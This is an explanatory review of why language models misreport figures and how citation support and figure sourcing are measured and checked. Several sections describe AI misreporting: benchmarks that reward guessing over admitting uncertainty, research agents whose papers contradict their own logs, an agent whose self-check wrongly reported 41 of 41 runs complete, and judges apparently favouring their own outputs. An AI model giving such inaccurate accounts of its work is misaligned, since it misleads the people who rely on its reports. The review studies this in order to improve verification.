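A model often receives a table as lines of text. The margin row might read "Operating margin | 11.8% | 12.4%", with the years on a line further up. To report the 2025 margin, the model has to match a value to both its row and its column.

Researchers call such a connection *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that when a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, a model's internal activity contains matching markers for each shape and its color. The model can use these markers to connect each color to its shape.

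Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists, using prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" followed by "Who loves pie?" They ran a model on two versions of a list, copied internal activity from one run into the other, and checked which answer the model gave. This let them separate the effect of an entry's position from the effect of its words.

Models could use position to find entries at the start and end of a list reliably. In the middle of a 20-entry list, position accounted for only about 20% of the outcomes in one small model, and its signal spread to neighboring entries, with the model depending more on the words themselves. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Adding up to 10,000 tokens of filler text further weakened the position signal for most entries in the first half of the list, which may be one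 reason models miss information in the middle of long documents.

A signal that spreads to neighboring entries could easily produce the wrong-year margin, because 12.4% is in the cell next to 11.8%. The experiments used lists, but *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that models read tables with many of the same components they use to copy information from ordinary text. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues interfered with the models' internal activity, so their results show how a value could get the wrong label, but not how often this happens.

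In stronger systems, unclear labels may be the bigger problem. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked AI agents 500 questions that each required one value from a financial database. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched on did best, answering 90.8% correctly. Of its 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period and 9 involved a similar but incorrect series, such as gross instead of net production.

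Many of the period errors came from the database's naming rules. It labels the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while the agent assumed the label would be 2023. Accuracy was above 95% for companies whose financial year ends in December, where both conventions agree. It was 64.7% for non-US companies with a March year-end, though on only 17 questions.

Kim and Huang, who work for the database's owner, Daloopa, argue that documenting these conventions could prevent most of the remaining errors. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it. A more capable model might detect the mismatch by checking the original filing, but it can't reliably infer an undocumented convention.

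The choice of column can also be ambiguous. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries. Of the system's 117 failures, 71 involved the wrong columns. A "stock price", for instance, could be the last closing price or one adjusted for events such as share splits. Some of the 71 only had an extra or missing column that didn't matter. But every failed query ran normally, so the user would have received a result with no error message.

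A unit is also a label. Annual reports often state "in millions" once, above a table, and leave it out of the cells. A model that doesn't connect that unit to a cell containing "412.6" could write $412.6 billion. This is a likely explanation for Llama-3.3-70B's scale errors in FAITH. The running example's table is safer because "million" is in every revenue cell.

### Calculating from the right values

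A model can have the right inputs and still get a derived figure wrong. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, has a separate category for answers that start from correct values but use the wrong formula or make an arithmetic error. A wrong formula needs a different remedy from an arithmetic error.

Tokenization can make arithmetic harder. Llama 3.1 8B, according to *IGC* (2025), groups digits in threes from the left. Suppose it has to add the 2024 revenue and the increase in the running example, both in thousands of dollars:

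| Number | Tokens without a comma | Tokens with a comma |
|---|---|---|
| 380100 | 380, 100 | 380 , 100 |
| 32500 | 325, 00 | 32 , 500 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left. Without commas, the token 380 in 380000 counts thousands, but the token 325 in 32500 counts hundreds, so the tokens don't line up for addition. Commas line them up, and Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that adding commas made both models much better at arithmetic. The benefit was smaller in larger models, which suggests that this source of error shrinks as models improve. An assistant can also avoid it by using a calculator or running code.

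A calculator won't correct the 7.9% growth rate, because the model did the arithmetic correctly on the wrong base. The two models that left out the shopping center's mortgage in FAITH made a similar mistake. Better models should choose the right formula more often, but some requests don't specify one. If someone asks how much the operating margin fell, both "0.6 percentage points" and "4.8%" are correct, while "0.6%" is wrong. Specifying the formula in the request removes the ambiguity.

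### A guess instead of a blank

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as leaving a blank. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and is only worthwhile when p is above 50%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and that optimizing models for these benchmarks encourages guessing. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

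They also show mathematically that some errors should arise before this stage, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

This argument is mainly about facts that a model has to know, so applying it to drafts is an inference. But a report template with a blank for customer retention is much like an exam question, and 94% is a plausible answer if the source table has no retention figure. Extra training on financial text can make invented figures more likely. Even models that did well on HALC-Bench's direct questions may do worse with a template that requires a number in every field, so the instructions should allow "not in the source" as an answer.

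The incentive to guess can also make the other causes worse. An agent that isn't sure whether a database's "2022" means the year ending in March 2022 or March 2023 could ask the user. But Kim and Huang's benchmark counts a declined answer as incorrect, so asking would score no better than reporting the wrong year.

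## How is it measured whether a citation supports a claim?

A person or a model reads a statement next to the source it cites and decides whether the source fully supports it. Researchers then report the share of statements or citations that pass. These scores are a reasonable guide to how well a system cites in general, but a weaker guide to whether its figures match the source, because a sentence with one wrong digit or year looks almost identical to its source.

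### The attribution standard

Most of these measures build on the test described earlier of whether a reader would affirm "According to P, s". Rashkin and colleagues turned it into a procedure for annotators. Annotators first see the output alone and decide whether they can understand everything in it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the output. Five people judge each output, and the majority judgment is used.

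Annotators were stricter about ambiguity when they couldn't see the source at the start. This matters for figures. If a draft contains "The operating margin was 12.4%" and never mentions a year, someone already looking at the table could assume the sentence is about 2024 and let it pass.

Under this standard, an output also fails if it alters even a slight detail, leaves out important context or is misleadingly worded. The annotators judge each output as a whole, so one unsupported phrase is enough to fail it. If the source is a table, they also see its title and the accompanying text, which often contain the unit or the year.

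### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied the standard to search engines that write an answer with links in it. They used two measures:

- *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement.

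Citation recall and citation precision are both necessary. An engine that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but low precision, because most of its citations would be irrelevant.

A citation can count toward precision even if it supports only part of a statement. The statement's citations must together support all of it, and none of them may do so alone. The formula is

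precision = (F + P) / N

where *F* is the number of citations that fully support their statement, *P* is the number of partial ones that meet this condition, and *N* is the total number of citations.

Here is a four-sentence draft of the running example with a misattributed margin. It cites the table's two rows as separate sources.

| Sentence | Cites | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
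| Revenue was $412.6 million in 2025. | Revenue row | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| That was 8.6% more than in 2024. | Revenue row | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The operating margin in 2025 was 12.4%. | Margin row | No | 0 of 1 |
| In 2024, revenue was $380.1 million and the operating margin was 12.4%. | Revenue row, margin row | Yes | 2 of 2 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%. Citation precision is (2 + 2)/5, or 80%, because each citation in the last sentence supports half of it. If the draft had cited the whole table once after each sentence, both scores would be 75%.

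If whoever judges support misses the wrong year, both scores rise to 100%.

### From human readers to automatic judges

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 human annotators judge whether citations supported the answers that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat gave to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Those versions of the systems are obsolete, but researchers still use both measures.

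Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the judging. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions, which systems answer by citing passages of 100 words. The judge is TRUE, an *entailment model*, meaning a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Its output is

φ(premise, hypothesis) = 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise.

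To score recall, the software joins all the passages that a sentence cites and uses them as the premise, with the sentence as the hypothesis. It counts a citation as irrelevant if the cited passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. Under ALCE's rules, the running draft gets the same 75% and 80% if TRUE classifies each sentence correctly.

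In the basic setup, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". When Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human annotators, its recall judgments were right 85.1% of the time and its precision judgments 77.6%. TRUE was accurate enough to rank the systems they tested. But a judge that is wrong about 15% of the time is poorly suited to measuring errors in figures, because leading models of 2025 got only about 4–11% of figures wrong on FAITH.

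Scores also become less reliable if a system optimizes for them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each factual question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the sample that people also judged, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 percentage points but the human judges' score by only 4.6. Despite these limits, ALCE became a common benchmark. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a 2025 survey of the field, found nine studies that had reused it.

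Many newer tests give a general language model the source and the statement and ask it whether the source supports the statement. This handles paraphrase and abbreviations better than a small entailment model does. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TracSum*, give the example of a trial with 50 participants, "23 to observation and 27 to radiation therapy". GPT-4o correctly classified this as supporting "27 participants were assigned to the RT group", but the entailment model TRUE did not. Over ten abstracts, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.80 with a human annotator's, compared with 0.61 for TRUE.

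### Finance and medicine

*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,008 questions that each compare two companies' quarterly reports. For every clause of an answer, the model has to list the supporting paragraphs, any financial concepts it uses and, if there is a calculation, a short program that performs it. Together, these trace a calculated figure almost completely to its source. GPT-4o cited 75.0% of the paragraphs that experts had chosen, but only 46.9% of the paragraphs it cited were on the experts' list. Of the programs it wrote, 26.3% ran.

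The benchmark also shows how much a general grade can hide. GPT-4o, used as the judge, gave its own answers 13.7 points out of 15 for accuracy, numerical correctness and support. Yet only 35.2% of the numbers in those answers matched a number in the expert's answer. The rest weren't all wrong, since an answer can include correct numbers that the expert left out. However, when GPT-4o judged whether the reports supported the answers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with those of human experts.

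The number check can also miss errors. It accepts any value within 1%, so revenue of $409 million would match $412.6 million. It also accepts values that match after multiplying by factors such as 1,000, so, as Long and colleagues describe it, $412.6 billion would match $412.6 million. Because it compares lists of numbers without their labels, it is a form of value matching and can miss a margin taken from the wrong year.

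TracSum covers medical summaries. Chu and colleagues collected 500 abstracts of melanoma trials and had models summarize seven aspects of each, such as participants, dosage and side effects, with citations to individual sentences. Citation recall here means the share of the reference summary's citations that the model also found; Liu and colleagues use the same term for a different measure. GPT-4o scored 78.2% on recall and 63.8% on precision. A much smaller model that Chu and colleagues trained to choose the sentences before writing scored 76.2% on recall and 77.0% on precision.

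A version of that model that was also given the whole abstract did worst on trial outcomes, where its citation recall and precision were both about 50%. Both were above 93% on treatment duration, but that result is less impressive because 69% of the test abstracts gave no duration, and the correct response for those was to cite nothing. An average over all seven aspects would hide the poor result on outcomes, which include many of a trial's most important figures.

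*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, software that splits each answer into statements and checks each one against the cited pages. The researchers used it to examine 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the best case they highlight, the sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

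SourceCheckup's judge seems fairly good. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that the judge agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *generating medical errors genai and erroneous medical references*, that was more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because a consensus smooths out individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than a single doctor.

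### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search engines and deep-research agents. GPT-5 then checked every statement in each response against every source the response listed, including sources the statement didn't cite. The audit can therefore detect when a response cites the wrong page even though the right one is on its list.

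For OpenAI's GPT-5 deep-research agent, 79.1% of citations supported their statement, and 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. It scored best among the agents, but the judge was also GPT-5, which may have helped it. The judge's correlation with human labels was 0.62 on 100 checks.

Some of the other results are hard to believe. Perplexity's agent wrote about 30 statements per response with about 0.2 citations each, and 58.0% of those citations were accurate, which makes three or four accurate citations per response. But the audit also found 97.5% of the agent's relevant statements unsupported, so fewer than one relevant statement per response had support. Both percentages can be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant to the question. The paper also gives two different accuracy rates for Gemini's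 agent, 50.3% and 40.3%.

Other benchmarks give these agents different scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. Much of the gap could come from different tasks and scoring rules.

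*Cited but Not Verified*, a May 2026 audit of 14 models, separates three properties of a citation: whether the link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether the page supports the claim. Links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on support. When the models searched more, support got worse while the other two stayed stable. A reader who clicks a few links and sees plausible pages could therefore trust the citations too much.

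*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines where errors enter research systems. In many of these systems, several agents read sources and pass summaries to an orchestrator, which writes the report. In two systems with stronger models, the earlier agents' main problem was hallucination, while the orchestrator's was citation errors. A third system, with a smaller model, hallucinated at every stage. To fix a misattributed number, a developer would need to know whether an agent misread the table or the orchestrator attached a correct value to the wrong source.

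The scores from these tests count different things, even where the names are similar:

| Results from | System | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, 2023 | Sentences that their citations fully support | 51.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT, factual questions | Sentences that their citations fully support | 73.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | Statements that the cited sources support | About 70% |
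| Chu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations that support the summary and match the reference | 63.8% |
| Long and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited paragraphs that experts also chose | 46.9% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 deep research | Citations that support their statement | 79.1% |

A citation can fail because of a wrong number, an exaggerated conclusion or an unrelated page, so none of these scores is an error rate for figures.

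### Do judges notice a changed number?

Early model judges often missed contradictions and errors of detail. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 judged support correctly 81–83% of the time, but that it and the other models often accepted statements that the source contradicted. Insensitivity to fine detail accounted for 30.6% of the errors the study analyzed, and *AttributionBench* (2024) also identified it as a main obstacle. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), researchers planted number errors in 74 answers. A model judge missed the errors in 41 of them, even when errors it mentioned only in its explanation were counted as caught.

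The most detailed newer test comes from Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*. They took true claims from fact-checking websites, changed the numbers so that the claims became false, and asked models for a verdict based on the evidence. Some changes replaced a number with a random one of the same length. Others wrote a different number in words, such as "fifty million" for 5,000,000, or put a minus sign before a percentage. These are some of the results without examples in the prompt:

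| Model | Rejected unaltered true claims | Caught random numbers | Caught changed numbers in words | Caught minus signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 96.7% | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7% | 91.1% | 68.5% | 62.7% |

The minus-sign results are the worst, but they come from only 51 claims, and a model might reasonably read an odd minus sign as a formatting slip. The first column is more of a problem. Suppose a draft has 100 figures, 5 of them wrong. A judge that performed as GPT-5 did on random numbers would catch four or five of the wrong figures but also reject about 23 correct ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms. False alarms should be less common with a small, clean table than with the long, messy evidence in this test.

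Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted fewer true claims (60.7%, down from 82.7%) when Aarnes and Setty replaced an exact number with a correctly rounded one preceded by "about". Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt helped the reasoning version of the model catch 88.2% of the minus signs, up from 58.8%, but it then accepted fewer unaltered true claims (63.1%, down from 71.5%). Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from rejecting more claims of every kind. *TabVer* (2024) avoids part of this problem by altering numbers only in claims that the judge has already accepted, then counting how many it still accepts.

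Small errors are harder to catch than random replacements, which are usually far from the true value. *FinGround* (2026) tested a verifier on 50 financial claims with wrong values within 5% of the correct ones. The verifier caught 71.4% of them. Most of those it missed were off by 0.3 percentage points or less, or by about 2% for amounts of money. The swapped digits in "$421.6 million" change the value by 2.2%. *FinGround* recommends that a person check every figure when small errors would have serious consequences.

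Training can help with near misses. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) trained models on claims with altered numbers, which raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for values within 10% of the original but by only 2.9 points for those more than 100% away. The improvement didn't carry over to pairs in which the claim stayed the same and the evidence changed, as can happen when a company restates its revenue after someone has written the draft. One trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million".

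Judges do well in easier settings. In *C2-Faith* (2026), they caught 93.1% of 130 swapped numbers in chains of reasoning, compared with 81.1% of moderately reworded steps. So a changed number isn't always the hardest error to catch. The difficulty probably depends on how much text the judge has to compare and how close the wrong value is to the correct one.

Misattributed figures are probably even harder to catch, because the number does appear in the source. *FinGround* reports that unstated time periods caused 19% of the errors its verifier missed.

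People can make this mistake too. In one TracSum case, the reference summary gave 533 as the number of patients in the study, while the model's summary gave it as the number who received two particular drugs. TRUE didn't treat these as a match, but the human annotator did, because "533 patients" appeared in both. The paper counts TRUE's decision as the error. But the number of people in a trial isn't necessarily the number who received a given treatment, so TRUE's decision may have been the more careful one.

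### One wrong figure among five right ones

Even a perfect judge can't show how many figures are wrong if it gives one verdict per sentence. Consider this one:

> Revenue rose by $32.5 million, or 7.9%, from $380.1 million in 2024 to $412.6 million in 2025, while the operating margin fell from 12.4% to 11.8%.

The sentence has six figures, and only the growth rate is wrong. Under the strict rule, the sentence fails and its citation recall is zero. Recall would also be zero if the assistant had invented all six figures. If the assistant had put each figure in its own sentence, recall would be 83%, although the draft would contain the same error. A more lenient judge that scores overall support might pass the original sentence because nearly everything in it is right.

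Liu and colleagues noted that a sentence can contain several separately checkable claims, and left finer scoring to future work. SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE now first split responses into statements. For figures, the natural unit is one number with everything needed to interpret it. The last figure above would become "The operating margin was 11.8% in 2025", with the year restored from earlier in the sentence. If the software drops the year when it splits the sentence, a checker can't detect that a margin comes from the wrong year.

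Scoring each figure separately would give the example five out of six and identify the 7.9% as the error. In a long report, the average still isn't much help, because one wrong figure in 200 gives a score of 99.5% and a reviewer who has to correct the report needs to know which figure failed.

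## Can software find the source of each figure?

Software can find the source of some figures. The best-tested program confirms the source of roughly a third of the traceable figures in AI-written research papers, and about nine in ten of its confirmations are correct. It leaves the rest of the figures for a person to check, and most of those are also traceable. Older programs make narrower checks, such as whether a number is possible given the rest of the paper.

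### Recalculating numbers within a paper

Psychologists used software to check numbers long before AI models wrote papers. Psychology journals report many results in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The *t* is a test statistic, 28 is the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size), and *p* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Because *t* and the degrees of freedom determine *p*, a program can recalculate *p* and compare it with the reported value.

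In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program called statcheck to check whether *p*-values fit their test statistics for 258,105 results in 16,695 articles. Half of the articles had at least one mismatch, and one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether the result counted as significant.

The program allows for rounding. In the example above, a *t* of exactly 2.0 gives *p* = .055, which contradicts "p < .05". But 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, so *p* could be as low as .0498, and statcheck accepts the result.

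statcheck's main weakness is that it can't read every result. In 49 articles that people had already checked by hand, it recognized only 67.5% of the results, missing most of those in tables and those with an extra number before the *p*-value. Using later data on 1,120 tests, Schmidt calculated in a postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that 60.4% of statcheck's flags were right and that it flagged 51.8% of the true inconsistencies. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) adds that the program leaves results it can't handle out of its output, so an author who sees no flag can't assume that it checked the number. But the paper also cites a study in which reporting errors fell at journals that had added statcheck to peer review.

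GRIM, a test that Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the total is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. The mean could be 3.45 but not 3.47.

Both programs compare a paper only with itself. A similar check would catch the wrong growth rate in "revenue rose 7.9%, from $380.1 million to $412.6 million". But if an assistant swaps two digits and then calculates growth from the wrong value, it gets "revenue rose 10.9%, from $380.1 million to $421.6 million", which the check would miss because the numbers are consistent. An operating margin from the wrong year would also pass, unless another number in the draft contradicted it.

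### Searching a database for the right calculation

A program needs the source to catch errors like these. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) introduces AggChecker, which tests whether a plausible database query returns the number in the text. A query is an instruction such as "count the rows that meet these conditions".

One of Jo and colleagues' test articles, about suspensions in American football, reported that three lifetime bans were for repeated substance abuse. The matching query, which counts players with an indefinite ban for that offense, returns four. When the researchers asked about the discrepancy, the article's author explained that the data had changed after publication.

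AggChecker has to find that query without help:

1. It collects the words around the number, including those in the previous sentence, the start of the paragraph and the headings.
2. It compares these words with the names and values in the database to find likely pieces of a query.
3. It runs tens of thousands of candidate queries for a typical article, and gives more weight to those that return the number in the text.
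4. It uses the clearer cases to estimate which columns the article is mostly about, which helps with the less clear ones.
5. It marks the number as wrong if the most probable query returns something else.

The third step is useful because most published numbers are right, but with so many candidates, an irrelevant query can return a wrong number by coincidence.

Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims in 53 articles and found that 12% of the claims were wrong. On its own, the program caught 70.8% of the wrong claims, but only 36.2% of its flags were right. That works out at about 94 flags, of which 34 marked real errors.

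AggChecker did much better with a person involved. Eight people, seven of them computer science majors, checked six articles under time limits, alternating between using AggChecker and writing their own queries. With AggChecker, they verified claims about six times faster and found all of the errors, compared with 30% when they wrote their own queries. In 82.6% of cases, they chose one of the program's top five suggestions.

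The six articles contained only three wrong claims, so the error-finding result is weak evidence. Writing a database query for every number is also an unusually slow way to check an article. The gain in speed is more convincing, and suggests that a program can save people time by listing likely sources even when its verdicts are unreliable.

### Misattributed figures in papers by AI agents

An AI research agent can leave thousands of result files, which makes a number's source much harder to find. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems each. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, had proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own work. Each agent ran experiments and wrote a paper, and its instructions required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in its logs.

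GPT-6 Astra then judged the 135 papers. It failed 114 on integrity, where one violation is enough to fail, and found that 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Those 85 included 14 of the 15 papers by Claude Opus 5, 14 by Kimi K3, and none by GPT-6 Astra itself.

Some agents checked their own work, but not independently. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the script that launched them. That script had left out four planned runs, so the program reported 41 out of 41 complete.

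Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether the agents had invented numbers or reported real ones in the wrong place, which the judge's verdicts don't show. They selected 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each one in the agent's files. They set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 were traceable, 47 had a value that belonged to something else, and 6 had no source in the files.

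So 47 of the 53 unsupported figures, or 89%, were misattributed. The sample deliberately included extra figures that the researchers' own checking program had accepted. After they adjusted for this, the share was 81%. (For the same reason, 53 out of 211 is not an error rate for the papers.) These are some of the misattributed figures:

| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | 0.0453, a standard deviation from a different experiment |
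| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | 0.99920, the score of the method it was compared with |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of a model | 0.1437, the error of another version |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |

Some of the six figures without a source came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them, so they weren't necessarily invented. The judge's reasons for failing papers also suggest misreporting more than invention. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on tracing numbers, but only 1% of those on results typed into the code instead of calculated.

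### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to find such errors. It follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model:

1. **Collect the figures.** The program extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It also stores the words around the number or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. **Collect the evidence.** It reads the values in machine-written result files, with their labels and file names. It ignores the agent's prose and code, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
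3. **Match the values.** It looks for entries that round to the figure at the precision used in the paper, the rule given earlier. For percentages, 8.04% also matches 0.0804.
4. **Compare the words.** It scores how well each matching entry's label fits the words around the figure, and keeps the highest score. Entries from bulk data, such as long arrays, don't count.
5. **Try false values.** It repeats the search with ten nearby values, called decoys. The real value must score higher than all of them.

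The score in step 4 is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where *C* is the set of words around the figure and *E* is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The top of the fraction counts the words they share. |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in either set, so long labels that overlap with almost everything get lower scores. The figure needs a score of at least 0.12.

To make the decoys, the program changes the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction. It then calculates

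p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. With no such decoys, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single one raises it to 0.18 and the figure fails. This test guards against chance matches, which are common in a large collection of files.

One paper in the sample gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain of particles. Two entries matched, and the better one was 0.87487 with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, and no decoy from 0.8739 to 0.8759 scored as high, so the program certified the figure. For the encoder result of 0.1000 described earlier, the best match scored 0.11, only just below the threshold, so the program didn't certify it. The human label for that result was "wrong source".

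The running example shows what the decoys can add. Suppose a results file stores the margins under "results, operating margin, 2025" and "results, operating margin, 2024", and a draft gives the 2025 operating margin as 12.4%. Take the words around the figure to be "operating", "margin" and "2025". The value matches the 2024 entry, which shares two of them, and there are five different words in all:

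s = 2 / (√5 × √3) ≈ 0.52

That is far above 0.12, so with the word score alone, the program would accept the wrong year. But one of the decoys, 11.8, matches the 2025 entry, which shares all three words and scores 0.87, so the program doesn't certify 12.4%.

The program avoided certifying the wrong figure partly by luck. Decoys change the last digit in steps of two, so if the true margin had been 11.7%, no decoy would have matched it and the program would have certified the wrong figure.

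The decoys can also stop the program from certifying a correct figure. In "the operating margin fell from 12.4% in 2024 to 11.8% in 2025", both years are close to both numbers, so the entries for 2024 and 2025 get the same score. Since 12.4 is a decoy for 11.8, the program doesn't certify 11.8% because of the tie.

### How well it works

The table shows how each step changed the results for the 211 labeled figures. The last column gives the share of deliberately false values that each method accepted in a separate test.

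| Method | Figures accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of traceable figures accepted | False values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching | 208 | 158 | 100% | 87% |
| Value and words, without bulk data | 103 | 95 | 60% | 19% |
| Value, words and decoys | 85 | 78 | 49% | 1.3% |

Value matching is almost useless for catching unsupported figures. It accepted 50 of the 53. Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the rate at 95% for the papers they used in development and 87% for papers they set aside for a final test.

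Some tools still depend on this kind of matching. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, which extracts data from scientific papers and compares each value with the source by approximate text matching. Such a method could give "421.6" a high score if the source has "412.6", because the two differ only in the order of two digits. SCILIRE also shows the user three source passages for each value, so a person can look for the error.

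The full checker is far more selective. Of the 85 figures it certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval: 84–97%). On the papers set aside for the final test, it was right on 27 of 29. Most of the improvement over value matching came from comparing words. The decoys didn't raise precision on the human-labeled figures, but they greatly reduced the number of false values the checker accepted, which would matter if an agent invented a number close to a real one.

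The checker misses most traceable figures. Its recall was 49% in the sample, but 34–39% after adjusting for the sample's extra certified figures. Of the 126 figures it left uncertified, 80 were traceable, so anyone who treated "not certified" as "wrong" would be mistaken more often than not.

The researchers examined 37 of the missed figures. For 18, a different entry, often a line in a log, scored higher than the right one. For another 13, the right entry scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words diluted the overlap. For the other 6, a decoy scored the same as the right entry.

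Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried replacing the word score with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings are close together. At about the same precision, this version certified only 21 figures, compared with 57 for the original, probably because labels often differ by one short code, such as "std" for a standard deviation, and embeddings blur the distinction.

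### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling instructions, the text around each figure and the three best-matching entries. The model recognized 95% of the traceable figures, about twice as many as the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported figures, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, so a plausible label seems to mislead the model.

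The checker and the model work best together. Of the 129 figures not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both, and 51 of those were traceable. When the model accepted a figure that the checker hadn't certified, it was right 80% of the time. That isn't accurate enough to approve the figure, but it could help a reviewer decide where to start. The model can't replace the checker entirely, because the checker's search supplied the entries that the model judged.

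The checker could process 99 of the benchmark's papers, which contain 14,577 figures. On average, it certified 76% of the figures in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Astra's average covers only four papers. The checker found about the same share of traceable figures for Sol as for the other agents, so easier file formats probably don't fully explain the gap.

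Claude Opus 5.5 is unusual because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave its papers high integrity scores, but the checker certified only 14% of its figures. A judge that reads a whole paper may concentrate on the main results. This one had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it could easily have missed problems in the other figures.

### A second judge

The benchmark's verdicts also depend on which model judges. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two models agreed on 22 of the 30.

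Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's second and the open models last. Claude was more lenient overall, and most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but the difference in leniency between groups could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software, and nobody established which was right when they disagreed. The ranking is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than the number of papers that failed.

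### Limits of the test

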